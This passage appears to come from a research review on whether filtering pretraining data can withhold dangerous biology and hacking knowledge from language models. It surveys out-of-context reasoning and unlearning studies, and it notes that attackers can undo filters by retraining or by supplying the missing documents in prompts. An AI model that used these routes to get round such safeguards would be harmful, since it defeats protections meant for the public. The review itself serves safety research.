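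Anthropic relies on monitoring using its Constitutional Classifiers, separate programs that check what users send and what the model writes, and block harmful content. But Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, so data filtering could still be worth having as a second layer. Monitoring doesn't make filtering redundant for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the classifiers.

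### Which claims did Anthropic measure?

O'Brien, who is now building a safety laboratory called Geodesic Research, welcomed Wei's account but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind about filtering. Wei had not described the filter, which could have been a simple list of banned terms or a multi-stage filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Wei had also not said whether Anthropic tested the model with textbook questions or longer, expert-designed tasks. This matters because a model might do badly on exam questions and still give useful practical help.

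O'Brien also asked what had replaced the removed documents. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents they removed with extra text on general biology, which prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Further training on safe material after pretraining might also help. If Anthropic did neither, some of the harm to legitimate science that Wei worried about may be avoidable.

His last question was whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Wei's wording suggests some of each. Wei reported small effects from narrow filtering and mixed effects from broad filtering, but gave no figures. Wei also called it likely that a sufficient filter would remove much of biology and chemistry, and expected the problem with tools to grow. These last two claims count most against filtering, and both are predictions. They may well be right, but outsiders can't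 check how Anthropic arrived at them.

Researchers could test some of this fairly cheaply. Another participant in the discussion estimated that training a model of 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, about the scale of *Deep Ignorance*, costs around $20,000. Testing how the results change in much larger models costs far more. O'Brien said that Geodesic and EleutherAI, a research group that worked on *Deep Ignorance*, had lacked the computing power to study this.

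### A filtered model for most people

O'Brien proposed a way to make filtering hinder science less. Perhaps only a few scientists need a model with dual-use knowledge, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. More than 99% of users would get the filtered version, which might be good enough for work up to about the first year of a doctorate. The developer would train the other version further on the removed material and offer it only to specialists who had registered in advance.

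Attackers can undo a filter by retraining the model, and the developer could use the same method to avoid pretraining a second model from scratch. Roland and colleagues' removable parts serve much the same purpose, but they have to be in place from the start of training.

Such a scheme needs a company to keep the specialist version on its own servers and check who uses it, since publishing that version's weights would give everyone the dangerous knowledge. It also doesn't answer the other objections. Members of the public could still use the filtered version to look up the missing knowledge, and if the model can infer that knowledge from ordinary science, they could get it that way too.

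### Filtering hacking data from a large model

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared filtered and unfiltered versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters and is far larger than the models in the academic studies. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed data on cybersecurity while trying to keep general programming skill, then tested in a controlled environment whether the model could find and exploit software weaknesses. The filtered model scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%.

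The filtered model failed twice as often, 19% of the time instead of 9.5%, but it still succeeded on about four tasks in five and outperformed the previous Kimi model. Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the most advanced hacking abilities.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model got better at hacking as its later training expanded. The company traced this to security material in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more carefully chosen text, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It removed both, but built K3.1 Pro on the same base as its predecessor. K3.1 Pro's remaining hacking skill might come from what that base had already learned, from general programming or from inference. Moonshot's comparison can't separate these, so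 it is better evidence that late filtering has a limited effect than that models infer what they haven't read.

By autumn 2026, O'Brien had become more pessimistic about open-weight models. He thought Moonshot's results looked fairly weak, and wrote that aggressive filtering might work for a while but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve." He also worried that *Deep Ignorance* had given too optimistic a picture.

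His reasons mostly concern retraining and lookup. In 2025 he played down the danger of attackers putting documents in a filtered model's prompt. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up his own programming, even though he already knows how to code. Someone with dangerous documents might get just as much help from AI in using them. This would be a serious problem for filtering even if no model inferred a withheld fact.

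### Three frames of a falling apple

None of these cases shows how much a far more intelligent system could infer. Writers on AI have long argued over that question, often using a deliberately extreme example. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a human civilisation that receives a few pictures from another universe, encoded in flickering stars. Over several decades, its scientists work out much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his evidence.

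Yudkowsky then claims, more boldly, that in our own universe a superintelligence applying Bayes' rule to webcam footage of a falling apple would have Einstein's general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame, although it might still prefer Newton's theory. Newton described gravity as a force between masses, while general relativity describes it as the curving of space and time.

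Yudkowsky accepts that inference has limits. One bit of data, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and data unrelated to a question can't help answer it. But he thinks these limits are far above anything people have achieved.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), taking his claim to be that the superintelligence would have good reason to believe the right theory, not just that it would think of the theory. A monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equation without deducing anything.

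titotal concedes that a few frames could reveal quite a lot, including that objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate. After that, each new frame mostly repeats the ones before. The frames also fit too many theories. The ground might act on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship.

Two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other, so Newton's theory isn't even an obvious candidate. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of two or three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Physicists needed purpose-built equipment, shielded from the wind, to measure the attraction between ordinary objects. To test general relativity, they photographed starlight passing close to the sun during an eclipse.

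Bayes' rule shows why intelligence alone doesn't get around this problem:

odds of general relativity against Newton after the frames = odds before × P(frames | general relativity) ÷ P(frames | Newton)

The two theories predict practically the same motion for a falling apple. The observed motion is therefore almost equally probable under either theory, and seeing it barely changes the odds between them. A superintelligence could calculate these probabilities more exactly than a person could, but it would also find that the odds barely change.

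Several readers who defended Yudkowsky focused on how an ideal reasoner would weigh hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Such a reasoner gives simpler hypotheses more weight. In the usual version, a hypothesis that takes K bits to write down gets a weight of about 2^(−K). One reader guessed that a fundamental theory of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, or about 8,000 bits. A couple of megabytes of images contain about 16 million bits, 2,000 times as many. On this view, the images contain more than enough information to pick out the theory.

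The calculation counts all the bits in an image as if they were evidence about physics. titotal's counterexample is a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on. Another commenter pointed out that a hypothesis has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics, and that describing these objects takes far more bits than describing the laws. A hypothesis with the wrong laws could therefore be preferred if its description of everything else is shorter. The ideal reasoner also needs unlimited computing power to compare all the possibilities.

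One defender argued that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind fluent in the mathematics. titotal doubted this for a machine that had seen three pictures, but agreed that general relativity could count as the simplest explanation for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism and experiments indicating that the speed of light is constant.

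That concession matters more for filtering than the apple example does. A filtered language model is much closer to Einstein's position than to that of an AI watching through a webcam, because it was trained on text about nearly every other subject, including the results of a vast number of experiments. titotal is right that deductions need suitable observations, but a filter aimed at one subject leaves most of the world's recorded observations in the training data, and some of them may be suitable.

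### A ceiling set by the data

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also argues that data limits prediction, although he was not writing about filtering. He was disputing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself faster and faster. Bostrom describes the speed of improvement as the effort put into it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall shows that if resistance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the speed levels off and there is no explosion.

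He thinks prediction meets this kind of resistance. A system that predicts by Bayes' rule can improve its calculations only until they are exact, and speed them up only as far as its hardware allows. Better starting beliefs would help, but the system has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence. That leaves better data, which has no fixed upper limit but has to come from contact with the world.

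Benthall's argument implies that a filter, by restricting the data, limits what a model can infer by thinking alone. The limit is P(F | D), the probability of the withheld fact F given the remaining text D. A more intelligent model can get closer to this limit, but it has no grounds for going beyond it.

The ceiling on how confidently a model can infer a fact from its data is low for some facts but close to certainty for others, and a model well below it can keep improving without new data. If a filtered model fails to infer a fact today, that is therefore weak evidence that its successors will fail on the same text. The ceiling also rises whenever the model gets more evidence, whether from a search tool or from a user who runs an experiment and types in the result. Benthall doesn't consider his argument decisive even against an intelligence explosion, and it is less reassuring about a model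 that can collect data.

If the text left after filtering fits several answers equally well, no model, however intelligent, can infer from it which one is right. But the model may still help someone find the withheld fact. If it narrows a thousand possibilities down to five, anyone able to test five can find the answer.

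## Can training assemble a missing fact from scattered hints?

An ideal reasoner would draw every conclusion that the remaining text supports. But language models are trained only to predict text, and this training may not combine hints from thousands of documents. Even plain statements carry over badly from one language to another, which is some reason to doubt that it will. If training does combine hints, a filter that judges one document at a time has a serious problem, because documents that are harmless individually may together reveal the missing fact.

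### A hidden value behind the documents

*Taken out of context* (2023) first defined out-of-context reasoning, but acknowledges that nearly everything a language model does fits its definition to some degree. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) narrows the term to reaching conclusions through non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the context window.

Sometimes the model combines two facts it read separately. Evans's example is naming the winner of the Nobel Prize in literature for the year Taylor Swift was born, without first writing down the year. In the inductive form, the model infers an underlying fact from many observations, none of which states it.

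The founding experiment on the inductive form is *Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues. They start from a hidden value z, which could be a place, a number or a rule. One process generates training documents from z, and another generates test questions:

d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)

Q ~ φ_E(z)

The symbol ~ means "drawn from". Each training document d depends on z without stating it. The test questions Q have a different form from the documents, and a model can answer them well only if it has learned z. The prompt contains none of the documents, and the model must answer without writing out any reasoning.

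A perfect reasoner applying Bayes' rule would become nearly certain of the right z after seeing enough informative documents. Treutlein and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning moves a language model towards the same answer.

### Locating a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues' best-known task hid five real cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) behind labels such as City 50337. Each training example gave the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and a named one, such as that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. The named cities were all at least 2,000 km from the labelled one, so that no close neighbour would reveal the answer. The researchers also added random errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it remembered from pretraining.

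One distance is a weak clue because it only places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the named one, and a circle thousands of kilometres wide passes near many cities. A second distance gives a second circle, which normally crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually rules out one of them.

Suppose, on a flat map, that the hidden city is 5,000 km from town A and 5,000 km from town B, which lies 6,000 km east of A. If x is the hidden city's distance east of A and y its distance north, both in thousands of kilometres, then

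x² + y² = 25

(x − 6)² + y² = 25

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 3, so y is either 4 or −4. The hidden city is therefore 3,000 km east of A and 4,000 km either north or south of it. Town C is 3,000 km east and 10,000 km north of A, which puts it 6,000 km from the northern point and 14,000 km from the southern one. A rough distance from C to the city is therefore enough to identify the right point.

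Errors in the distances widen each circle into a ring, but the area where the rings overlap shrinks as more are added. If each distance were typically wrong by 300 km, 5,000 distances in varied directions would still locate the city to within about ten kilometres. Locating it also requires knowing where the named cities are, which a model learns in pretraining.

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They trained each copy in a single pass over 25,225 examples, 5,045 for each hidden city. When asked which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer to pick out a typical food of the hidden city's country from foods of neighbouring countries, giving the right one a 57% probability, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned food.

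A perfect reasoner would have named all five cities, so the models inferred much less than the text implied. Their estimates of new distances to faraway cities were off by 283 km on average. The models did worse on cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one, probably because fine-tuning had included no distances that short.

### Ruling out lucky guesses

Paris is a natural guess when someone asks about an unnamed city, so the fine-tuned model might get some answers right without using the distances. Comparing it with the original model wouldn't rule this out, because the original often refuses to answer such questions, which makes its score artificially low.

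Treutlein and colleagues mostly used a stricter comparison, a shuffled baseline. They measured how much probability the same fine-tuned model gave to one label's correct answer when they asked it about other labels. A model that has learned which city each label stands for should give "Paris" a high probability for City 50337 and a low one for the other labels.

A model that answered "Paris" every time would be right about one of the five cities and score 20%. It would be just as likely to say "Paris" when asked about the wrong label, so its shuffled baseline would also be 20%, and the comparison would give it no credit. GPT-3.5 consistently beat its own shuffled baseline in the city task.

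### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks needed different kinds of inference. In the coin task, each training example gave the result of a single flip of a named coin, and the models had to learn how biased the coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. The models were not very accurate in absolute terms, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. From these probabilities alone, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had learned from in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all eight with GPT-4.

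The function task replaced the city labels with strings of six random letters, each standing for a simple function such as x + 14 or "divide by 3 and round down". Most training examples gave one input and its output. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 could often define the function correctly in Python code, and could sometimes work out the input from the output. It could learn functions with unusual constants, such as x + 883, but struggled with those that combined multiplication and addition. It was also bad at applying one hidden function to the result of another, beating the baseline by only 6%.

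A follow-up analysis in the discussion under Treutlein and colleagues' announcement found a weak correlation, about 0.16, between how well each model computed a function on unfamiliar inputs and how well it defined that function. A filtered model might therefore apply a missing principle in its work but fail a direct question about it, or the other way round.

The parity task has the most awkward implication for filters. Each variable has a hidden value of 0 or 1, and each training example reveals only whether the sum of a few variables is odd or even. Take four variables, a, b, c and d, and these four statements:

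- a + b + c is odd
- a + b + d is even
- a + c + d is even
- b + c + d is odd

The four variables have 16 possible combinations of values. Each statement eliminates half of those that remain, so all four statements leave only one combination, in which a and d are 1 and b and c are 0. But with only one or two of the statements, each variable is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. A reviewer who wanted to hide the value of a could examine each statement separately and correctly conclude that it contained no evidence about a. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models assigned an average probability of 80% to the right values in their version of this task.

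### The same documents in a prompt

The models might have only memorised the examples during training, then worked out the answer from them when asked. To check, Treutlein and colleagues gave an ordinary GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the relevant documents in its prompt and asked the same questions, again without letting it write out any reasoning.

With the examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks and essentially failed on cities, coins and parities. If it couldn't combine examples it was shown, it probably couldn't have recalled them from its weights and combined them within a single answer. The inference therefore most likely took place during fine-tuning.

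The comparison between fine-tuning and prompting wasn't entirely fair. Fine-tuning used far more examples, up to 32,000 relevant ones in the parity task, although increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference. Treutlein and colleagues also chose tasks on which they expected fine-tuning to work, and made no special effort to get good results from prompts. A model that could write out its reasoning might do much better. The result doesn't show that training is generally a better way to combine evidence than reading it in a prompt, but it does show that a developer can't test for this kind of inference just by pasting the hints into a prompt and checking whether the model infers the missing fact.

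GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks both were tested on. On three of them, it was no better at predicting new examples of the training task, so its advantage there came from inferring more from what it had learned. Treutlein and colleagues thought this ability would probably improve with scale, but a comparison of two models, whose design and fine-tuning method may have differed, is weak evidence for a trend. If they are right, that is a reason not to extrapolate from Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective in larger models.

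### How far this is from a real filter

As with filtered data, no document in the city task states the answer, but the task was much easier than inferring a withheld fact from a web crawl. Treutlein and colleagues built each dataset around the hidden values, so almost every example was relevant, whereas real hints would be scattered among billions of documents about other things. They note that the variety of real pretraining data might help inference as well as hinder it.

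Most of the tasks also gave the hidden value a label, such as "City 50337", that appeared in every relevant example. The model could therefore tell that these examples were all about one thing. The hints to a withheld fact have no such shared label.

Treutlein and colleagues knew this was a weakness, so they designed a task without labels. For each model they picked two functions from a list of five, such as 3x and x − 1. Each training document gave three input-output pairs from one of the two, chosen at random. The documents did not name either function or indicate that there were two. The models chose the right pair in a multiple-choice test more often than the baseline and could also give the number of functions, but their scores were poor. The models may still have tied what they learned to the documents' unusual format.

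Models succeeded at nearly every task that Treutlein and colleagues tried, though the researchers had to adjust the difficulty. They still thought models of the time were unlikely to piece together missing facts from scattered hints in cases that mattered for safety, because those cases would need much more complex reasoning and the results were already unreliable on simple problems. They were unsure whether this ability would make later models dangerous.

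### Linking a label to a known concept

One reader of the announcement argued that the results were less surprising than they looked. GPT-3.5 already has a concept of Paris, connected to France, French food and everything else it learned about the city in training. On this account, fine-tuning only has to connect "City 50337" to that concept. At first the label activates many concepts very slightly. Each training example strengthens whichever connections would have improved the prediction, until the label reliably activates the right concept. The model can then use what it already knew about Paris to talk about the hidden city.

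A later reviewer of *Connecting the Dots* similarly argued that it is natural for training to find a single location, because learning it is simpler than learning thousands of unrelated distances and improves all the predictions at once.

This can't be the full explanation, because a model can learn the training task without being able to answer the questions. In the discussion, someone familiar with the experiments noted that the models were much more reliable at predicting new training examples than at describing the underlying facts.

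In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked inside a model for such a connection. They repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They also included a task in which a model learns to choose risky options, without any mention of risk, and later describes itself as a risk-taker.

They fine-tuned the model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights alone. As a network processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, h. The adapter can change that list differently for every token, but Wang and colleagues found that it mostly added something close to a fixed list, v, multiplied by a varying amount:

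new h = h + (amount × v)

They compared the adapter's changes on training examples with its changes on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and nearly all of them lay along the same line. Researchers call such a vector a steering vector because adding it pushes the model towards a concept. In one case, the vector partly revealed the concept. For a model trained to choose safe options, the words most strongly associated with the vector included "cautious" and several words for lowering or reducing, in different languages.

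Wang and colleagues then trained steering vectors directly, without an adapter. In the city and function tasks, they added the vector only at the label. This was enough for the model to answer questions about the hidden city or function, often at least as well as it did with an adapter.

When Wang and colleagues put adapters in every layer of the network, Gemma almost completely failed to identify the hidden cities and functions. An adapter in a single well-chosen layer worked much better, probably because it had less capacity to memorise the examples. The vectors did not closely resemble the difference between the model's internal states for the label and for the real name, and repeated training runs produced quite different vectors. Wang and colleagues therefore offer only a rough hypothesis that fine-tuning steers the model towards a concept it already has.

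The city task may have been easier than recovering a withheld fact would be, because Treutlein and colleagues hid which label meant Paris but left GPT-3.5's knowledge of Paris intact. A developer who filters out a dangerous subject is trying to stop the model from forming the relevant concepts at all, so the model may have nothing to connect the hints to.

That is only partly reassuring, because a model can also represent things it has never read about by combining familiar parts. It can understand the function x − 176 without having seen it in pretraining, because it knows about subtraction and the number 176. Some withheld facts are probably new combinations like this. Another participant in the discussion worried that training could use one inferred concept as a building block for the next, until the model had learned things far removed from anything in its training data. None of the five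 tasks tested that, but the weak results on combining two hidden functions suggest that GPT-3.5 would have had little success at it.

A model's tendency to connect what it learns also produces errors. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same mechanism leads models sometimes to draw correct conclusions from newly learned facts and sometimes to invent false ones. The model associates concepts that occur together, even when they are unrelated. For example, it might learn that several residents of a town speak a certain language and support a certain football club, then assume both about the next resident. The guess about the language is sensible, but the guess about the club is much less so. Someone who relied on a filtered model's inferences about a dangerous subject would have trouble telling the good ones from the bad.

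### From a description to a name

Research since 2024 has found more examples of out-of-context reasoning but has not shown it to be reliable. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation, such as inferring rain from a wet lawn. They fine-tuned the models on 300 questions and answers for each of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these behaviors without giving examples.

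Next, they put examples of one chatbot's replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them itself, and asked the model its name. If it was using the descriptions from training, the examples should have made the right name more probable:

P(right name | examples) > P(right name | no examples)

GPT-4o passed this test convincingly only for Pangolin. For Axolotl, the examples made the right name less likely. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. The results may be uneven because some patterns are easier to spot than others. An answer in German is obvious, for example, while few people would notice the first letters of the words.

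In some ways this task was easier than the city task, because the training data stated what each chatbot does and the model had to make only one connection. GPT-4o's failures therefore suggest that models don't automatically combine everything in their training data. But the second experiment showed that the descriptions could have an effect even when the model didn't reliably name the chatbot. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more words that began with vowels. A copy already trained on the chatbot descriptions learned this pattern more strongly than one that wasn't.

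*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) used out-of-context reasoning to give one model a known secret, so that the researchers could test ways of getting it out. They fine-tuned the model to give hints about a word that appeared nowhere in its training data or prompt, and it learned the word anyway. As in the city task, the fine-tuning data centered on the hidden value, and the hints sometimes made the word easy to guess.

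Few groups have studied the inductive form. Evans's March 2026 reading list has only four papers under that heading, none newer than 2025. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, so its failures are weak evidence of what the best ones can infer.

### Hints in pretraining

The experiments above all used fine-tuning, but a filter's effects depend mainly on pretraining. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small models from scratch solely on statements about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. The seven kinds of statement covered facts such as the distance between two cities, or whether two lines, each joining a pair of cities, crossed. None gave a city's coordinates.

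Park then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's internal numbers. The probe could usually recover the cities' positions from models trained on just one kind of statement. Park also trained a model on all seven kinds and plotted its internal representation of the cities with a standard method that didn't use the probe. The plot resembled a world map. Pretraining had assembled thousands of hidden values from scattered relations between them.

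Park also invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and introduced them to the seven-task model through fine-tuning. Training on angles between cities let the model use Atlantis in the other tasks too, but training on distances taught it only those distances. Adding distances to another kind of statement often made the results worse. When Park instead included Atlantis in pretraining from the start, the probe located its cities as accurately as any others.

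GPT-3.5 had identified hidden cities from distances and directions, but those were famous cities it already knew. Atlantis was new to Park's model, and distances alone did not give it a place on the internal map. This fits the idea that fine-tuning works best when it can connect a label to an existing concept. It also suggests that fine-tuning experiments could underestimate what a model infers in pretraining, when the internal map is still forming. In Park's models, the map was essentially fixed after about the first 15% of training. However, these were small models trained in an artificial world, and Park does not extend the findings to large models trained on ordinary text.

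Luck may matter as well. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on the same kind of city data, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

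All 278 models had predicted their pretraining data about equally well, with losses within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 reached 30%, and 216 stayed in a range that Yang and Park count as no real generalisation. Most models answered the unmixed questions well, so those scores gave little indication of which models would succeed on the mixed ones.

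The difference came largely from the models' internal maps. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the cities' true coordinates inside the network raised accuracy on the mixed questions from 17% to 90%. Assigning the same coordinates to the wrong cities had no effect. Yang and Park also improved a bad model by training its internal representation to match a good model's, but training it to give the same answers as the good model didn't help.

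If large language models vary in the same way, a developer who finds that one filtered model can't infer a withheld fact can't assume that another model trained on exactly the same text would also fail. The usual measures of training progress might not reveal the difference between the two models.

Yang and Park also trained models on data in which no statement ever connected a city in the Americas with a city elsewhere. As expected, these models formed two separate maps, since the data contained little evidence about how the two fitted together. More surprisingly, later fine-tuning on all seven kinds of statement, now including connections between the two groups, blurred the maps into each other without joining them properly. None of 25 attempts produced real generalisation. This is mildly encouraging for filtering, because removing the text that connects two subjects might keep a model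 from relating them, even if it knows both and later reads some of the connecting text. But a web crawl connects almost every subject to every other in many ways, so a filter would rarely separate two subjects this cleanly.

It is still unknown whether any of this happens with dangerous subjects in ordinary training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a research agenda, cites *Connecting the Dots* and asks whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a real filter. It also asks how much data that would take, how good the data would have to be and how the answer changes with scale. The agenda says these questions can be studied in simple settings, but that the most useful evidence would come from realistic changes to the training data of the most advanced models.

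## How much related knowledge would have to be removed

If a model can combine what it reads, withholding a fact may require removing some of the facts that imply it, as well as every statement of the fact itself. Researchers who study deep unlearning try to determine how many of those other facts must be removed. Unlearning edits a finished model, so the success or failure of its methods is poor evidence about filtering. But the researchers' account of deduction also applies to filtering, because whether some facts imply another doesn't depend on how a developer tried to remove it.

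Retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted data amounts to filtering, and researchers often call it the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that even this method reliably removes only information that the training data explicitly contain, not what a model can infer from the remaining data.

They also doubt that anyone can define well what to remove. Deleting the copyrighted images of Spider-Man leaves photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue might work, but it would remove far more than anyone intended. Their real example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons pictures, which can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse. This is weak evidence of inference and closer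 to leakage, because the training data included personal photographs in which Mickey appears.

### When the remaining facts imply the answer

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an exact definition. Let K be the facts a model knows, R a list of rules of inference and U the facts that a developer removes. K \ U is then what remains. Applying the rules to the remaining facts, and then to whatever they produce, until nothing new appears gives the deductive closure, Ω(K \ U, R). The developer has deeply unlearned a fact k if

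k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where ∉ means "is not in". For filtering, K would be the facts stated in the unfiltered training data, and U the facts whose statements the filter removes.

If Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father, then Anna is Clara's grandmother. Deleting only "Anna is Clara's grandmother" does not withhold that fact, because the other two facts still imply it. Wu and colleagues call this superficial unlearning. To withhold the fact, the developer must also delete at least one of the other two.

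Deleting both premises would also work, but deleting one is enough. A removal is minimal if restoring any one of the deleted facts would make the target available again. Here there are two minimal removals, each consisting of the target and one premise.

### What it costs to cut every derivation

Now suppose that the data support the same conclusion in three ways:

- Anna is Ben's mother, and Ben is Clara's father.
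- Anna is David's grandmother, and David is Clara's brother.
- Anna is Otto's wife, and Otto is Clara's grandfather.

Each pair implies that Anna is Clara's grandmother, at least in a family without half-siblings or second marriages. No premise appears in more than one pair, so deleting one premise can break only one derivation. The developer therefore has to delete the target and at least one premise from each of the three pairs. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to do this with the fewest deletions.

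The deleted premises may themselves follow from other facts. If each of the three had three separate derivations, the developer would have to delete nine more facts, and those might be derivable too.

When derivations share premises, far fewer facts have to be deleted. If all three derivations of the target relied on Ben being Clara's father, deleting that one premise would break them all. The table shows the total number of deletions, including the target, when every deleted fact before the last layer has three derivations.

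| Layers of derivations | Deletions if no derivations share a premise | Deletions if each fact's three derivations share one premise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 |

Forty is a bad case, since a sensible developer would, where possible, delete premises that don't follow from anything else. But to delete a premise, a filter also has to find every statement of it in the training data. Suppose a filter has a 90% chance of completely removing any given premise, and that these chances are independent. Its chance of removing ten premises is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and missing just one can restore a whole derivation.

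### A hundred invented people

To test unlearning methods against their definition, Wu and colleagues needed a set of facts with known connections. Real databases were too incomplete. For example, one might record that country A borders country B but not that B borders A. So they invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They used 48 rules to connect the family facts.

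They fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on all 700 facts. They then tried four unlearning methods on 55 of the family facts, one at a time, and calculated two scores:

recall = deleted facts in the closest minimal removal ÷ all facts in that removal

accuracy = other facts the model still knows ÷ all other facts

The "closest" minimal removal is the one the method came nearest to completing. Finding it exactly can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every large case. Wu and colleagues used an approximation that picks one premise at random from each derivation of the target, then does the same for the derivations of each chosen premise. It then puts back any fact that didn't need to be removed. Repeating this with different random choices produced between 6 and 17 minimal removals for more than half of the facts.

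No method averaged 0.8 on both scores in any model. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to get worse at predicting the target, performed best. In Llama 2 7B, it kept 77% of the other facts once recall had reached at least 0.8, so removing a single fact also removed about 160 others. The damage was much greater for family facts than for birthplaces and jobs.

A filter wouldn't necessarily remove that many facts. By the definition, deeply unlearning one of these facts can require removing more than ten, so most of the 160 were lost because the method was crude. A filter that deleted only the necessary statements would avoid that loss, provided its developer knew which ones they were.

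A recall below 1 means that the method hasn't completed any minimal removal, so the target still follows from the remaining facts. Even a recall of 0.8 is therefore a failure by Wu and colleagues' definition. However, that definition concerns what someone could deduce from the facts, and the experiment did not test whether the models made those deductions themselves.

### Facts that only make another fact likely

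In a real family, David might be Clara's half-brother and Otto might have remarried, so two of the three derivations would make it likely, but not certain, that Anna is Clara's grandmother. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that much real knowledge is connected in this uncertain way. Someone could guess who runs a company, for instance, from reports that a certain person oversees its operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions, but fixed rules handle such clues badly.

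Wei and colleagues replaced the rules with a judge, a separate language model that scores from 0 to 5 how strongly a set of facts supports the target. They count the target as unlearned if

f(G, e) ≤ γ

where e is the target, G is the set of related facts the model still holds, f is the judge's score and γ is the highest score the developer will accept. The judge also sees how confident the model is in each fact. On 50 test cases its scores mostly agreed with those of three PhD students, who tended to overlook possible inferences when there were 50 to 100 facts to consider.

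For each of two models, the researchers took 200 targets from a large database built mainly from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and looked for chains of up to three facts that supported each target. In most of their comparisons, counting this support lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20%. A score of 1 means the judge could no longer infer any of the targets. The largest percentage drops are misleading, since a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as 74% even though the method had barely worked before the drop. One of the more successful methods fell from 0.70 to 0.53.

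In one case, a model had apparently unlearned that a certain firm of architects designed an office complex in Toronto. It still retained the facts that the firm was known for its connection with a property company and that this company owned the complex. Those facts don't prove who designed the complex, but they make the firm a good guess. Facts in which the model had low confidence also helped, since unlearning looked more effective when Wei and colleagues counted only high-confidence facts.

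Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, questioned the models directly, using six forms of reasoning. For example, after training a model to unlearn that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they might ask which continent his country was in. They tried six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the results depended heavily on the form of reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, one method eliminated 63.5% of the correct answers to questions that required following a chain of facts, but only 27.6% when the question required inferring that a premise was false because its consequence was false.

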